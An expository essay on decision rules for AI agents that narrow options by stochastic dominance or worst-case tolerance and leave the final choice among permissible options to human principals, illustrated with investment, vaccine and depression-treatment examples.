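# Reserving choices among permissible options for human principals to make

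## Permissible options and the proposal to let people choose among them

A decision rule takes the options open to a chooser and returns the ones the chooser may take, called the permissible set. Expected utility maximization, the standard rule in economics and much of philosophy, almost always returns a single option, so anyone who follows it rarely has a choice left to make. Other rules exclude only the options that are clearly worse than another available option, so they often leave several permissible.

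The number of options a rule permits matters for AI agents, which are systems that choose and act on behalf of a person or group, called the principal. If the rule permits only one option, the agent takes it, but if the rule permits five, something else has to determine which one the agent takes. One proposal is to make this a reserved choice, which the principal makes and the agent must not.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for a version of this in *Human in the Loop!*. Her machines would recognize hard choices, in which the alternatives are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation parity. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she said the models should then present these choices to us. She expects the change to be expensive but considers it necessary if AI is to follow human values. The mechanics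 of the proposal require only a rule that sometimes leaves more than one option open, so they do not depend on her theory of value.

### When a rule leaves more than one option

*Exceeding Expectations* (Christian Tarsney, 2018) states the standard rule that an option is permissible if and only if no available option has a higher expectation. To calculate an option's expectation, one gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Two options can therefore both be permissible only if they tie exactly for the highest expectation. If money is the measure, a certain payment of $12 ties with a fair coin toss that pays $4 or $20, since the toss also averages $12. If the certain payment were one cent higher, the coin toss would no longer be permissible.

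Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked: neither is preferred and they are not equally good. A rule for such preferences cannot insist on an option at least as good as every other, because when the leading options are unranked against each other no option passes and the rule returns nothing. The usual rule is laxer and permits any option to which no other is preferred. For a set of options S,

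C(S) = { x in S : no y in S is preferred to x }.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, compare choosers who have one utility function with choosers who have several. In one of their examples, each option has two scores. An option with scores of 9.47 and 3.05 beats one with 7.25 and 1.79 on both, so only the first is permissible when the choice is between those two. Compared with an option scoring 9.1 and 8.88, the first option is slightly ahead on one score and far behind on the other, so both are permissible. If each option had a single score, both would be permissible only if they tied.

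Conflicting objectives are one source of unranked pairs. Risk is another, even where money is all that counts.

### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. This is first-order dominance; economists also use less demanding second- and higher-order versions. An option is undominated if no other available option dominates it, and a simple decision rule permits exactly the undominated options.

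Suppose an agent must invest its principal's money in one of four projects, with returns in thousands of dollars. A pays 10 for certain, and D pays 9 for certain. B pays either 4 or 20, and C pays either 3 or 20, in each case with equal probability. The table shows each project's chance of returning at least a given amount.

| Project | At least 3 | At least 4 | At least 9 | At least 10 | At least 20 |
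|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B dominates C because it is at least as good in every column and better in the column for 4. A likewise dominates D because it is better in the column for 10. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is more likely to return 9 or 10 but only B can return 20. The permissible options are therefore A and B.

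The result differs from a ranking by average return, which would put B first at 12, then C at 11.5, A at 10 and D at 9. C is excluded and A is kept, even though C has the higher average, because B matches or beats C at every level and no single option does the same to A.

The comparison uses only the probability of each amount, so it does not matter which event brings the money or whether B and C depend on the same coin. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets on one coin toss. The first pays $1 on heads and the second pays $2 on tails. The second dominates because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a greater chance of winning $2, even though the first does better if the coin lands heads.

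Tarsney calls the ban on dominated options almost entirely uncontroversial among decision theorists. The ban makes sense because, whatever amount a defender of C might give as the reason for choosing it, B is at least as likely to pay that much. His own view, which he describes as radically revisionary, goes further. He holds that dominance is the whole of rational choice under uncertainty, so any undominated option is permissible. The only earlier advocate he knows of is the economist Charles Manski, who concluded that any decision rule respecting weak and stochastic dominance is rational and that expected utility maximization has no special status among such rules.

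An agent that filters options and then asks its principal to choose needs only the uncontroversial principle that bans dominated options. That principle justifies removing C and D. The agent does not have to assume that A and B are equally sensible for this particular principal, because it does not choose between them.

However, which options are permissible depends on what counts as the outcome. Tarsney proves that enough independent uncertainty about everything else a person cares about can create dominance where there was none. Suppose the principal cares about total wealth, and the uncertainty in the rest of that wealth follows a Laplace distribution (symmetrical, sharply peaked, with fairly heavy tails) with a scale of 100 thousand dollars. When this uncertain sum is added to each project's return, B dominates A, so only B is permissible. A and B are both permissible only if the principal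 judges the project's return by itself, as the rest of the example assumes.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Two permissible options might be equally good, or they might be unranked. Philosophers distinguish these cases with the small improvement test, which Wang (2025) applies to AI agents in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. If two options are equally good, slightly improving one must make it better than the other. Wang's main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who is torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. A slightly greater contribution to the war would not settle the choice for him, so his original options were not equally good.

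If A rises from 10 to 10.5, it is better than before, but B remains undominated because only B has a chance of reaching 20. The rule had therefore left A and B unranked rather than tied. When a certain $12 was tied with the coin toss, one cent was enough to break the tie.

The gap is very wide, since neither project dominates the other as long as A yields more than 4 and less than 20. If A yields 19 for certain and the alternative is an even chance of 4 or 20, the rule still permits both, though few principals would hesitate to choose A. Tarsney accepts the same consequence where lives are at stake. Without background uncertainty, dominance does not require anyone to prefer saving 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 to saving 10 lives with probability 0.51. A principal may therefore prefer one of two options even when the rule does not rank them.

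Wang makes a similar complaint about Pareto optimization, the engineering method that discards an option only if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the others. The remaining options can include pairs that people would rank immediately, pairs they regard as equal and pairs they find truly hard to compare, and the method doesn't distinguish among them. Wang tentatively proposes an ensemble of scoring functions, each of which weighs the objectives in a defensible way. The agent would prefer one option to another only when every function scores it higher.

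The same method can be applied to risk. Suppose one function values money in proportion to the amount and another values it by its logarithm, so that each doubling counts the same. Project B is worth a certain 12 under the first function and about 8.9, the square root of 4 times 20, under the second. If A is worth 10 or 10.5, the functions disagree and both projects remain permissible. If A is worth 12.5, both functions rank A above B. The functions now disagree when A is worth between about 8.9 and 12, which is much closer to the range in which a real investor might hesitate. But someone had to decide which functions belong in the ensemble, and Wang offers the scheme as a conceptual exploration and does not test it.

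### What an agent can do with two permissible options

An agent choosing between A and B can simply pick one, such as the first on its list or the one it has already begun. This takes no effort, but the choice then depends on the order in which the options happened to come up.

The agent can also choose at random among the permissible options. Wang notes that randomizing is fast, takes few resources, and may be fairer. It also cuts the causal link between the agent's internal states and its actions, which weakens any case for holding the agent accountable for the result.

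The agent can use a second rule to choose among the permissible projects. If it takes the one with the higher average, it invests in B. If it takes the one with the better worst case, it invests in A, which cannot return less than 10. Whoever writes the second rule makes the choice in advance for every case the agent will meet. Wang considers a more ambitious variant in which the agent settles the choice by deliberating until its own priorities change, as people sometimes do. Wang argues that no known technology lets an agent do this the way humans do, and that an agent free to revise its objectives might revise them in ways nobody wants.

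The agent can instead ask its principal to choose among the permissible options. Benavoli and colleagues report that a variety of human behavior fits a similar two-stage procedure, in which people first narrow a set to the options that no other option beats and then choose among those by some further criterion. When the agent asks, it carries out the first stage and its principal carries out the second.

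### The reserving design in steps

The agent begins by generating options, and every later step depends on which ones it generates. If it never thinks of a fifth project, that project cannot enter the permissible set, however good it is.

Next the agent filters the options with its decision rule. It need not wait until the list is complete, provided the rule has a property that Benavoli and colleagues treat as a minimal requirement of rationality, path independence:

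C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ T).

Filtering one batch of options first and then adding the rest gives the same result as filtering everything together. If the agent finds A and D first, it can discard D. When it later finds B and C, it compares them with A alone and is left with A and B, as before. An agent that searches for options over days can therefore drop dominated ones as it goes.

Then it presents a menu, the options actually shown to the principal, which may be fewer than the permissible set. With two projects, the menu can include both, but it has to describe more than their average results. If the principal saw only the averages, 10 for A and 12 for B, B would look better and the choice would seem already made. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, stress this for decisions that people carry out only once. Their example is a town that gets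 most of its electricity from solar farms and must decide whether to add a gas plant or battery storage. The town will build only once, so it has to consider the whole distribution of possible results for supply and emissions.

The principal chooses, and the agent carries out the choice. If the principal names A, the agent invests in A and does not revisit its own scores to find a reason to prefer B.

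Hayes and colleagues describe a procedure very similar to the reserving design in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains systems with rewards for several objectives. In a learning phase, the system computes a set of policies without knowing the user's utility function. The user then picks the policy that suits them best in a selection phase, and the system runs it in an execution phase. Hayes and colleagues assume that the user has a utility function that becomes known in the selection phase. The reserving design does not need this assumption, because a principal with incomplete preferences may have no single utility function to reveal.

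Wang describes a medical case that follows much of the same sequence. Researchers used historical records of American transplants to simulate hundreds of policies for deciding how far a donated liver should travel. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how transplants were distributed by severity of illness. They identified the policies that were worse than some alternative and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. In this case, people choose the rule. Once officials have adopted one, an algorithm ranks the patients for each liver without anyone weighing geography against urgency again.

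### Three arrangements that resemble it

In many systems a person approves or vetoes a single proposal. Chang cites autonomous weapons that a human must initiate, and others whose decisions a human can abort. If the investment agent worked like this, it would choose between A and B itself, propose B, and wait for a yes or a no. A principal who refused would get the default outcome and might never learn that A was available.

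A recommendation leaves people more freedom than a reserved choice does. Someone who receives advice can ignore it and take project C. Chang observes that judges and loan officers may treat a machine's output as final, disregard it or do something in between. The reserving design gives the principal a real choice, but only among the options the filter has passed.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system that restricts which options people can choose, and contrasted it with advice. In their experiment, 1,600 people played a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. At each turn an AI agent scored the possible moves, the system blocked those that scored too far below the best, and the player had to pick from the rest. Players with this support did about 30% better than players on their own, and more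 than 2% better than the AI agent by itself. A person choosing from a narrowed set can therefore improve on the machine's own choices. But the designers tuned the size of the set to raise the score, and every player had the same goal. The experiment tested skill, and does not show how well a menu serves principals who want different things.

The most similar approach is an agent that asks because it is unsure what its principal wants. Chang lists this among the existing ways of keeping a human in the loop, where an algorithm uncertain of its reward function observes or consults people to learn it. Such an agent asks to gather information, so it may have less reason to ask as it learns. When a choice is reserved for the principal, the agent must still ask even if it knows everything there is to know about the principal, including that the principal has not ranked A against B.

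An agent that is learning a fixed ranking treats a principal's answer as evidence about that ranking and can reuse it next time. Under the reserving design, the answer settles only the case at hand, so a principal who picks A in March and B in June need not have made a mistake either time. Benavoli and colleagues show that people who must state a preference between options they cannot rank will sometimes reverse themselves, and that a machine that assumes they have one complete ranking will treat perfectly rational people as error-prone.

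## Sets that keep the best option for every possible preference

The agent in the investment example removed projects C and D without knowing how its principal feels about risk. It could do so because, for anyone who likes money, one of the two remaining projects is at least as good as both C and D, whatever their attitude to risk. This is the coverage guarantee, which means that the set contains a best option for every preference the principal might have within a stated class.

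In the example, the class is everyone who never prefers less money to more and who ranks gambles by expected utility. A utility function assigns each amount of money a number representing how much the principal values it, and a gamble's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The class includes cautious savers, keen gamblers, and a debtor who cares only about having 20 thousand dollars by Friday. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic Dominance*, a set of lecture notes, introduces dominance as a way to work out what people will prefer with minimal knowledge of their utility functions.

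### Why dominance amounts to unanimity

The guarantee depends on the theorem that one option stochastically dominates another exactly when every principal with an increasing utility function finds it at least as good and some find it strictly better. "Increasing" here means never falling as the amount of money rises, though the function may be flat in places.

To see why dominance produces agreement, list the possible amounts from lowest to highest as x₀, x₁, ..., xₙ and write expected utility as a sum of steps:

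E[u(X)] = u(x₀) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × P(X ≥ xᵢ), summing over i = 1, ..., n.

The principal is sure of the lowest amount and gains each further step in value with the probability of reaching it. If the utility function is increasing, no step is negative. If X dominates Y, X is at least as likely to reach every step, so no term in the sum is smaller for X than for Y. For projects B and C the amounts are 3, 4 and 20, and everything cancels except one term:

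E[u(B)] − E[u(C)] = 0.5 × [u(4) − u(3)].

This can't be negative, and it is positive for anyone who values 4 above 3. Hayes and colleagues give the same argument for continuous distributions, with an integral in place of the sum.

Conversely, if X does not dominate Y and their probabilities differ somewhere, then Y must be more likely than X to reach some level t. A principal whose utility is 1 at or above t and 0 below it has an expected utility equal to the probability of reaching t. This principal prefers Y, so the preference for X is not unanimous. A and B both survive because someone who must have 10 prefers A and someone who must have 20 prefers B. Few people care only about reaching one level, but the argument still works if every extra dollar adds some utility, as long as it adds little enough.

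Coverage holds when there are finitely many options, meaning that the set contains a favorite option of every principal in the class. If nothing dominates a principal's favorite, it is in the set. If another option dominates it, that option is at least as good for the principal, so it is also a favorite. Repeating this step eventually leads to a favorite that nothing dominates. With infinitely many options, the steps may never end. For example, if the options were guaranteed payments of every amount below 10, each would be dominated by a slightly larger one, and the filter would remove them all.

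Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* that the filter may also keep options that no principal needs. Suppose a project E pays 4 with probability 0.25, 9 with probability 0.5 and 20 with probability 0.25. A does not dominate E because A cannot reach 20, and B does not dominate E because B is less likely to reach 9. But a principal who tossed a coin to decide between A and B would get 4 with probability 0.25, 10 with probability 0.5 and 20 with probability 0.25, which is E with the 9 raised to 10. So the average of A's and B's expected utilities is never below E's, and for every principal either A or B is at least as good as E. Keeping E makes the menu longer but does not break the guarantee.

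### The analyst and the investor

Investment theory has long divided the work this way. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) described each portfolio by its average return and its variance, the average squared distance from that average. A portfolio is efficient if no other offers a higher average without more variance, or less variance without a lower average. Markowitz suggested combining statistics with expert judgment to estimate the returns, then computing the efficient combinations of average and variance. The investor would choose among these combinations, and the analyst would find the portfolio that provided the chosen one. He added that the investor must really want to judge portfolios by average and variance, and that the estimates must be reasonable.

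In the four-project example, his test gives the same answer as dominance. A and D have no variance, while B has a variance of 64 and C has one of 72.25. A beats D and B beats C, which leaves A and B.

The two tests can disagree, as they do about a certain 10 and an even chance of 10 or 20. The gamble can't do worse and may do better, so it dominates, but Markowitz's test keeps both because the gamble has more variance. His test can also discard an option that a principal wants. A project that pays 900 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing has an average of 9 and a very high variance, so the certain 10 eliminates it, even though the project may be the only option that could give a principal the 900 they need. Markowitz acknowledged that investors who care about the skew of returns, as well as their average and variance, would accept some fair bets. He thought his rule was reasonable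 for institutions that want to avoid gambling. His test is guaranteed to keep the best option only for investors who care about nothing except average and variance.

Stochastic dominance lets the analyst use the whole distribution. The analyst assumes something general about investors, such as that they like money or dislike risk, and removes a portfolio only if all investors of that kind would agree to remove it. Levy's *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* (1992) traces the method's first uses to 1932, but dates its development and wide use in economics and finance to 1969–1970. A central paper from that period is Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy's *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1969), which Tesfatsion cites in *Stochastic Dominance and the Maximization of Expected Utility* (1976). Levy's textbook *Stochastic Dominance* (2010) covers both this method and Markowitz's.

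### What second-order dominance adds

Many investors are risk-averse, meaning they never prefer a gamble to a guaranteed payment equal to its average payout. Each extra thousand dollars is worth no more to them than the one before. An analyst who can assume risk aversion has fewer kinds of investor to satisfy, and so can remove more options.

The test is second-order dominance, and the easiest way to state it uses shortfalls. Choose a target t and work out how far an option falls short of it on average, counting zero whenever the result meets the target. X second-order dominates Y if its average shortfall is no larger for any target and is smaller for at least one:

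E[max(t − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(t − Y, 0)] for every t, with < for some t.

This holds exactly when every risk-averse principal with an increasing utility function finds X at least as good as Y and some find it strictly better. The proof follows the same plan as before, but replaces the principals who care only about reaching t with principals who value every dollar equally up to t and don't value money beyond t. Their expected utility is t minus the average shortfall below t. One can build every increasing, risk-averse utility function from the utility functions of these simple principals, so if they all find X at least as good as Y, every risk-averse principal does too.

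If A pays a certain 10 and B has an even chance of paying 4 or 20, second-order dominance still keeps both. For a target of 10, the average shortfall is 0 with A and 3 with B, but for a target of 20 it is 10 with A and 8 with B. If A paid 12, it would match B's average without the risk, and B would be ruled out. Both projects therefore remain permissible only when A pays more than 4 and less than 12. Under first-order dominance the upper limit was 20, so a certain 19 from A rules out B under second-order dominance but not under first-order.

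But this filter no longer keeps the best option for every principal. Suppose A pays 12 and the principal is the debtor who needs 20 by Friday. The agent would remove B, the only project that could save the debtor. Second-order dominance gives a shorter menu because it relies on a stronger assumption about the principal, and the best option may be missing when that assumption is false.

### Several objectives at once

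Reservoir operators want to supply irrigation water, generate power and avoid floods, but these aims conflict. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) write that engineers usually handle such conflicts by combining the aims into a single reward and adjusting the numbers until the system behaves acceptably. They object that this leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should decide.

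Their alternative, the "decision support" scenario, is for users who can't easily specify what they prefer. A system again learns a set of policies and lets users choose one, but they never have to write down a utility function because it is implicit in their choice.

The system should compute a coverage set, which contains, for each utility function u in the class, at least one available policy that maximizes u. If two policies maximize exactly the same utility functions in the class, the set needs only one of them.

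How to find a coverage set depends on whether users will carry out their policy many times or only once. Over many repetitions, they may care only about average results, and then the system can apply Pareto optimization to the averages. For a single use, this can remove the policy a user would prefer, as Röpke and colleagues show with a patient choosing between two treatments. The first is equally likely to give full effectiveness with no comfort (1, 0) or full comfort with no effectiveness (0, 1). The second always gives 0.45 on both objectives. The first averages 0.5 on each objective, so comparing averages would remove the second. But this patient wants a balance and values a result by multiplying the two scores, which makes the first treatment worth 0 whatever happens and the second worth 0.2025.

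For one-time decisions, Hayes and colleagues extended stochastic dominance to several objectives. With two objectives, their test takes every possible pair of scores and compares how likely each option is to score at or below that pair on both objectives. One option dominates another if its probability is no higher for every pair and lower for at least one.

They also built an algorithm that learns the undominated set by trial. For each option, it keeps a table of how often each combination of scores occurs and divides the counts by the number of trials to estimate the distribution. It adds a bonus to options it has tried less often, to avoid dropping them too early. It then works out which options remain undominated, tries one of them at random, updates the table and repeats.

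One test simulated a choice between five vaccines, each with scores from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. The algorithm had to learn the probabilities from the trials. It found the correct set, vaccines 1 and 3, after about 120,000 trials. In another test with five options, it found both undominated ones after about 100,000 trials. A doctor could not run that many trials on a patient, so in practice the estimates would have to come from medical records or a simulator. Because each test had only five options, the experiments show that the method works but not how well it scales.

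The vaccine results also show why the whole distribution matters. Vaccine 3 has the better average on both objectives (3.8 against 3.7 for safety and 3.5 against 1.85 for effectiveness), so a filter that compared averages would discard vaccine 1. But vaccine 1 never scores below 2 for safety, while vaccine 3 has a 20% chance of scoring 1, so a traveler who is afraid of side effects may well want vaccine 1.

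The guarantee is weaker for several objectives than it is for money. Suppose treatment X gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment Y gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. X passes the test against Y because, for any pair of scores, X is no more likely than Y to score at or below that pair on both objectives, and only Y can give (0, 0). The filter therefore removes Y. But a patient who values outcomes by multiplying the two scores gets 0 from X and an expected 0.5 from Y, so the filter has removed the only treatment that could help that patient.

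Hayes and colleagues often describe their result as covering every increasing utility function, but their proof for two objectives also requires that having more of one objective never makes the other more valuable. Economists call people who meet this condition multivariate risk-averse. The patient who multiplies does not meet it, because comfort is worth more to them when the treatment works.

Röpke and colleagues observe that the earlier set implicitly treats the objectives as independent of each other. Their own test also requires the dominating option to be better on at least one objective considered by itself. This keeps Y, because X and Y offer the same chances on each objective separately. But if X's first result improved from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), Y would be removed, and the patient would be no better off. Röpke and colleagues prove that if everyone with a strictly increasing utility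 function strictly prefers one option to another, the preferred option dominates the other under their test. They prove the converse only for multivariate risk-averse people, so they limit their coverage guarantee to that group. An agent that uses either filter needs some reason to think its principal belongs to it.

### Bad options that survive the filter

Even when the guarantee holds in full, it ensures only that the set contains a good option for each principal, and the other options may be terrible for that principal. Suppose any return below 8 would bankrupt the person the agent works for. A never returns less than 8, but B does half the time. B is still permissible because some other principal would want it and the filter does not distinguish between principals in the class. Second-order dominance also keeps B, because B has the higher average return.

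First-order dominance keeps long shots in the same way, because an option stays in the set if it has any chance of a better result than any other option can reach. A project that pays $21,000 with one chance in a million, and otherwise nothing, is worth about two cents on average. First-order dominance still permits it, because neither A nor B can pay $21,000. Second-order dominance removes it, because A has a much higher average and no risk. But if the prize were $20 billion, the long shot would be worth $20,000 on average, more than either A or B, and second-order dominance would keep it too.

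The agent can remove more of these options if it knows more about its principal. The guide to multi-objective methods recommends starting with everything already known about the user's utility and choosing the type of set to fit. An agent that knew about the bankruptcy threshold could restrict the class to people who would be ruined below 8. If it also knew that they put avoiding ruin above any gain on offer, it could drop B. Another approach, in Levy's textbook, is "almost" stochastic dominance, which is meant to avoid paradoxes that the ordinary rules can lead to. The almost rules allow small violations of the dominance condition and so ignore extreme preferences. They suit a choice between a certain 19 and an even chance of 4 or 20, since the gamble is more likely to exceed a given amount only when that amount is between 19 and 20.

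Either method makes the menu safer by letting the agent, or its designers, decide more about what the principal could reasonably want. If they misjudge this, the principal may lose the best option without knowing it existed. A worst-case guarantee addresses the problem more directly by limiting how much the principal can lose by choosing any option in the set.

### Will the principal avoid them?

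Defenders of the design can reply that including B does no harm. A principal who would go bankrupt below 8 can see that B might pay 4, and will choose A. The principal may know about a loan repayment that the agent doesn't know about, which is a good reason to leave the final choice to the principal. But the principal has to actually make that choice, because an agent that tossed a coin between A and B would bankrupt this principal a quarter of the time.

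In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) are less confident that the principal will choose well. They argue that researchers have concentrated on computing coverage sets and neglected how the user will find the best policy in one, although a poor selection can leave the user much worse off. In their model, people can't observe their own utilities exactly, so they compare options using utilities with normally distributed random errors added.

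This model supports the reply to some extent. If the true utilities of two options differ by d and each error has standard deviation σ, the chance of picking the worse one is Φ(−d / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. People choose wrongly about 24% of the time when d equals σ, but only about 0.2% of the time when d is four times σ. Most mistakes therefore happen between options that are nearly equally good, where choosing the worse one does little harm. Bankruptcy makes a large difference to utility, so a principal who understands the danger should rarely choose B by accident.

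But people also make systematic errors, which don't become rare just because the stakes are high. Birnbaum (2001), in *Decision and Choice*, defines the paradoxes of choice as cases in which people systematically violate a theory that was supposed to describe their decisions. A menu that emphasizes B's higher average, or the 20-billion-dollar prize, may push many principals in the same direction. The long shot also requires them to judge a one-in-a-million chance, which few people have experience doing. The reply also depends on principals knowing which outcomes are dangerous for them. Someone who has forgotten about a loan condition, for example, will not notice that a return of 4 breaches it.

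An agent can make a large set of options manageable by how it asks about preferences. Zintgraf and colleagues compared several ways of asking, in computer simulations and with human users, including having people choose repeatedly between two options and having them rank each new option against those already seen. Ranking gave a more accurate picture of what people wanted, and users liked it best. The system used the answers to decide which option to show next, so people did not have to inspect the whole set. However, a principal who stops early has chosen only among the options the system selected.

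## Sets in which every option is good enough

The worst-case guarantee protects principals from the bad options that a dominance filter can leave in the set. It ensures that whichever option the principal chooses, the result falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount, so even a random choice should come close to the best.

To make this worst-case guarantee, an agent needs a single score that defines "best", so that it can rank all the options and measure the gaps between them. The coverage guarantee required only a class of preferences that the principal might have.

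Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) developed the guarantee in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* with medical advice in mind. Programs that learn from rewards usually recommend one action in each situation, and they expected doctors to resist advice that left so little choice. They also observed that the best few treatments often differ very little in effect. The doctor can then choose among them using information the program lacks, such as the patient's medical record or the cost of a drug.

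### A set of actions for every situation

The starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, the user takes an action a in the current state s, receives a reward that averages R(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward from state s onward.

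An ordinary policy assigns each state either one action or a probability for each action. A non-deterministic policy Π instead assigns each state s a non-empty set of actions, Π(s), for the user to choose from. Despite the name, the policy contains no probabilities. Because there is no assumption about how the user will choose, the guarantee has to hold even for the worst choices the sets allow.

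The worst-case value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the actions a′ in Π(s′). The worst-case value of a state, V(s), is the lowest Q among the actions that Π permits there. Ordinary planning uses the same equation with a maximum in place of the minimum, so standard software can solve it. One reverses the sign of every reward, allows only the actions in Π, and asks for the optimal policy. The answer is the most damaging series of choices open to the user.

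A policy is acceptable if, for every state s,

V(s) ≥ (1 − ε) V*(s).

If the tolerance ε is 0.05, the user's expected total is at least 95% of the optimum, whichever permitted actions they take. Bad luck can still produce a poor result, because the guarantee is about averages. Adding an action to a set can lower the worst-case value but never raise it, so if a policy fails the test, every larger policy that contains it fails too.

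### Why two acceptable policies may not combine

Suppose a plan runs for two years, without discounting. The principal can choose a project worth 50 or 46 in the first year, and one worth 50 or 48 in the second. The best total is 100, so a 5% tolerance requires at least 95 over both years, and at least 47.5 in the second year alone.

One policy offers both projects in the first year and only the 50 in the second. Another offers only the 50 in the first year and both projects in the second. Their worst totals are 96 and 98, so both policies are acceptable. But if the agent merges them and offers both projects each year, the principal can take the 46 and then the 48, for a total of 94. That total is too low because taking the 46 leaves too little of the tolerance for taking the 48.

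Somebody therefore has to decide in which year the principal gets a choice. Milani Fard and Pineau look for the policy with the most permitted actions in total. They also mention a variant that sums the logarithms of the set sizes, which favors spreading the options evenly over the states. The two policies here tie on both criteria, since each offers two projects in one year and one in the other.

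The conservative policy avoids the conflict by testing each action separately. It permits action a in state s if

R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) (1 − ε) V*(s′) ≥ (1 − ε) V*(s).

The left-hand side is the total value if the user later loses as much as the tolerance allows. In the example, taking 46 in the first year gives 46 + 47.5 = 93.5, which is below 95, so the policy leaves it out. The 48 in the second year passes. Because the test for one action does not depend on which others are in the set, there is only one conservative policy, and its actions are safe in any combination. The drawback is that the user has fewer options. The policy excludes the 46 even though it would have been harmless if the second year offered only the 50.

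Milani Fard and Pineau state that if no action can be added to an acceptable policy without breaking the guarantee, that policy contains the conservative one. Their search for larger sets starts from the conservative policy. The two-year example contradicts their claim. Nothing can be added to the policy that offers a choice in the first year, because adding the 48 would break the guarantee, but the conservative policy includes the 48. A search that starts from the conservative policy would never find the policy that offers the choice.

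### Depression treatments at four tolerances

Milani Fard and Pineau applied their method to a clinical trial in which more than 4,000 patients with depression could receive up to four treatments in succession. The state combined the treatment step with the patient's score on a symptom questionnaire, divided into four bands, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. There were 19 treatments. The reward was 1 if the patient's depression went into remission and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value was the probability of remission. The table shows which treatments the policy permitted at the second step as the tolerance rose.

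| Symptom score | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | Cognitive therapy | No change | Adds sertraline | Adds bupropion, and citalopram with buspirone |
| 9 to 12 | Citalopram with bupropion | No change | Adds citalopram with cognitive therapy | No change |
| 12 to 16 | Venlafaxine | No change | Adds citalopram with buspirone | Adds cognitive therapy |
| 16 to 27 | Cognitive therapy | Adds citalopram with cognitive therapy | No change | No change |

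With no tolerance, each band has one treatment. At a tolerance of 0.02, the four bands have eleven treatments between them, and a doctor with a mildly depressed patient can choose among four. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest giving doctors the whole table. A doctor who wanted to rely on the system would use a small tolerance, and one who trusted their own assessment more would use a larger one. The doctor would then control the number of treatments offered as well as the choice among them.

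The search took 1.4 seconds with no tolerance and about two minutes with a tolerance of 0.02. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, and this problem had 304.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimated probabilities, which came straight from the frequencies in the trial. Milani Fard and Pineau left uncertainty about the model to future work, but it matters a great deal when the tolerance is this small. If the best plan gives a 30% chance of remission, a tolerance of 0.02 permits a loss of 0.6 percentage points, while a remission rate measured in 100 patients has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The true remission rates of two treatments in the same cell of the table could easily differ by several times the permitted loss.

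### The four projects under a 20% tolerance

The investment example involves a single choice, so the worst-case test is simple. Project B has the highest average return, $12,000. A 20% tolerance on expected return admits every project that averages at least $9,600, so A ($10,000), B and C ($11,500) qualify and D ($9,000) does not.

This set includes C, which adds nothing to the menu because B dominates it. C passes because the test compares only averages, and C's is only 500 below B's. The coverage guarantee selects a different set, A and B.

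They can also differ in the opposite direction. If the tolerance is 10%, the cutoff rises to 10.8 and the set becomes B and C. It now excludes A, the best project for the principal who must have 10, but still includes C, which is useless to them.

An agent can apply both tests, first removing dominated projects and then any whose average is too low. With a 20% tolerance, A and B remain, and both guarantees hold. With a 10% tolerance, only B remains. The worst-case guarantee still holds, because removing options cannot make the worst remaining option worse, but the coverage guarantee fails.

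The principal's protection depends on how the agent scores the projects. B passes a test based on average returns, but it could still bankrupt a principal who needs a return of at least 8. If the agent knew about this threshold, it could score each project by its probability of returning at least 8. A and D would then score 1, and B and C would score 0.5. A 20% tolerance would permit only A and D, and the principal could pick either without risking bankruptcy.

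When options are scored by expected return, one extreme option can eliminate all the others. If the agent finds the $20 billion long shot, whose expected return is $20,000, the cutoff rises to $16,000 and all four of the original projects drop out. The only option that still counts as good enough is one that almost certainly pays nothing. A dominance rule would have kept A and B as well.

A percentage tolerance also depends on where the scale starts. If every project cost 8 to set up, the net averages would be 2, 4, 3.5 and 1, and a 20% tolerance would admit B and C but not A. Researchers sometimes define the tolerance as a fixed amount below the optimum instead, which gives the same set before and after subtracting the cost.

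According to Milani Fard and Pineau, even an agent that trusts its score has reason to offer more than the top option, because the score leaves out things like side effects. The tolerance then limits how much of the score a principal can give up to get something the score does not count, and only the principal can say whether that exchange is worth it.

### Two experiments with sequences of choices

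Researchers have tested whether people do better when a machine narrows their options. All of these experiments measure performance on a known score, such as the number of forest tiles saved or photographs correctly labeled. They do not measure how much control people had over the outcome, and they do not cover choices for which no score exists. In such choices, two principals may pick different options and both be right, whereas if two people label the same photograph differently, at least one is wrong.

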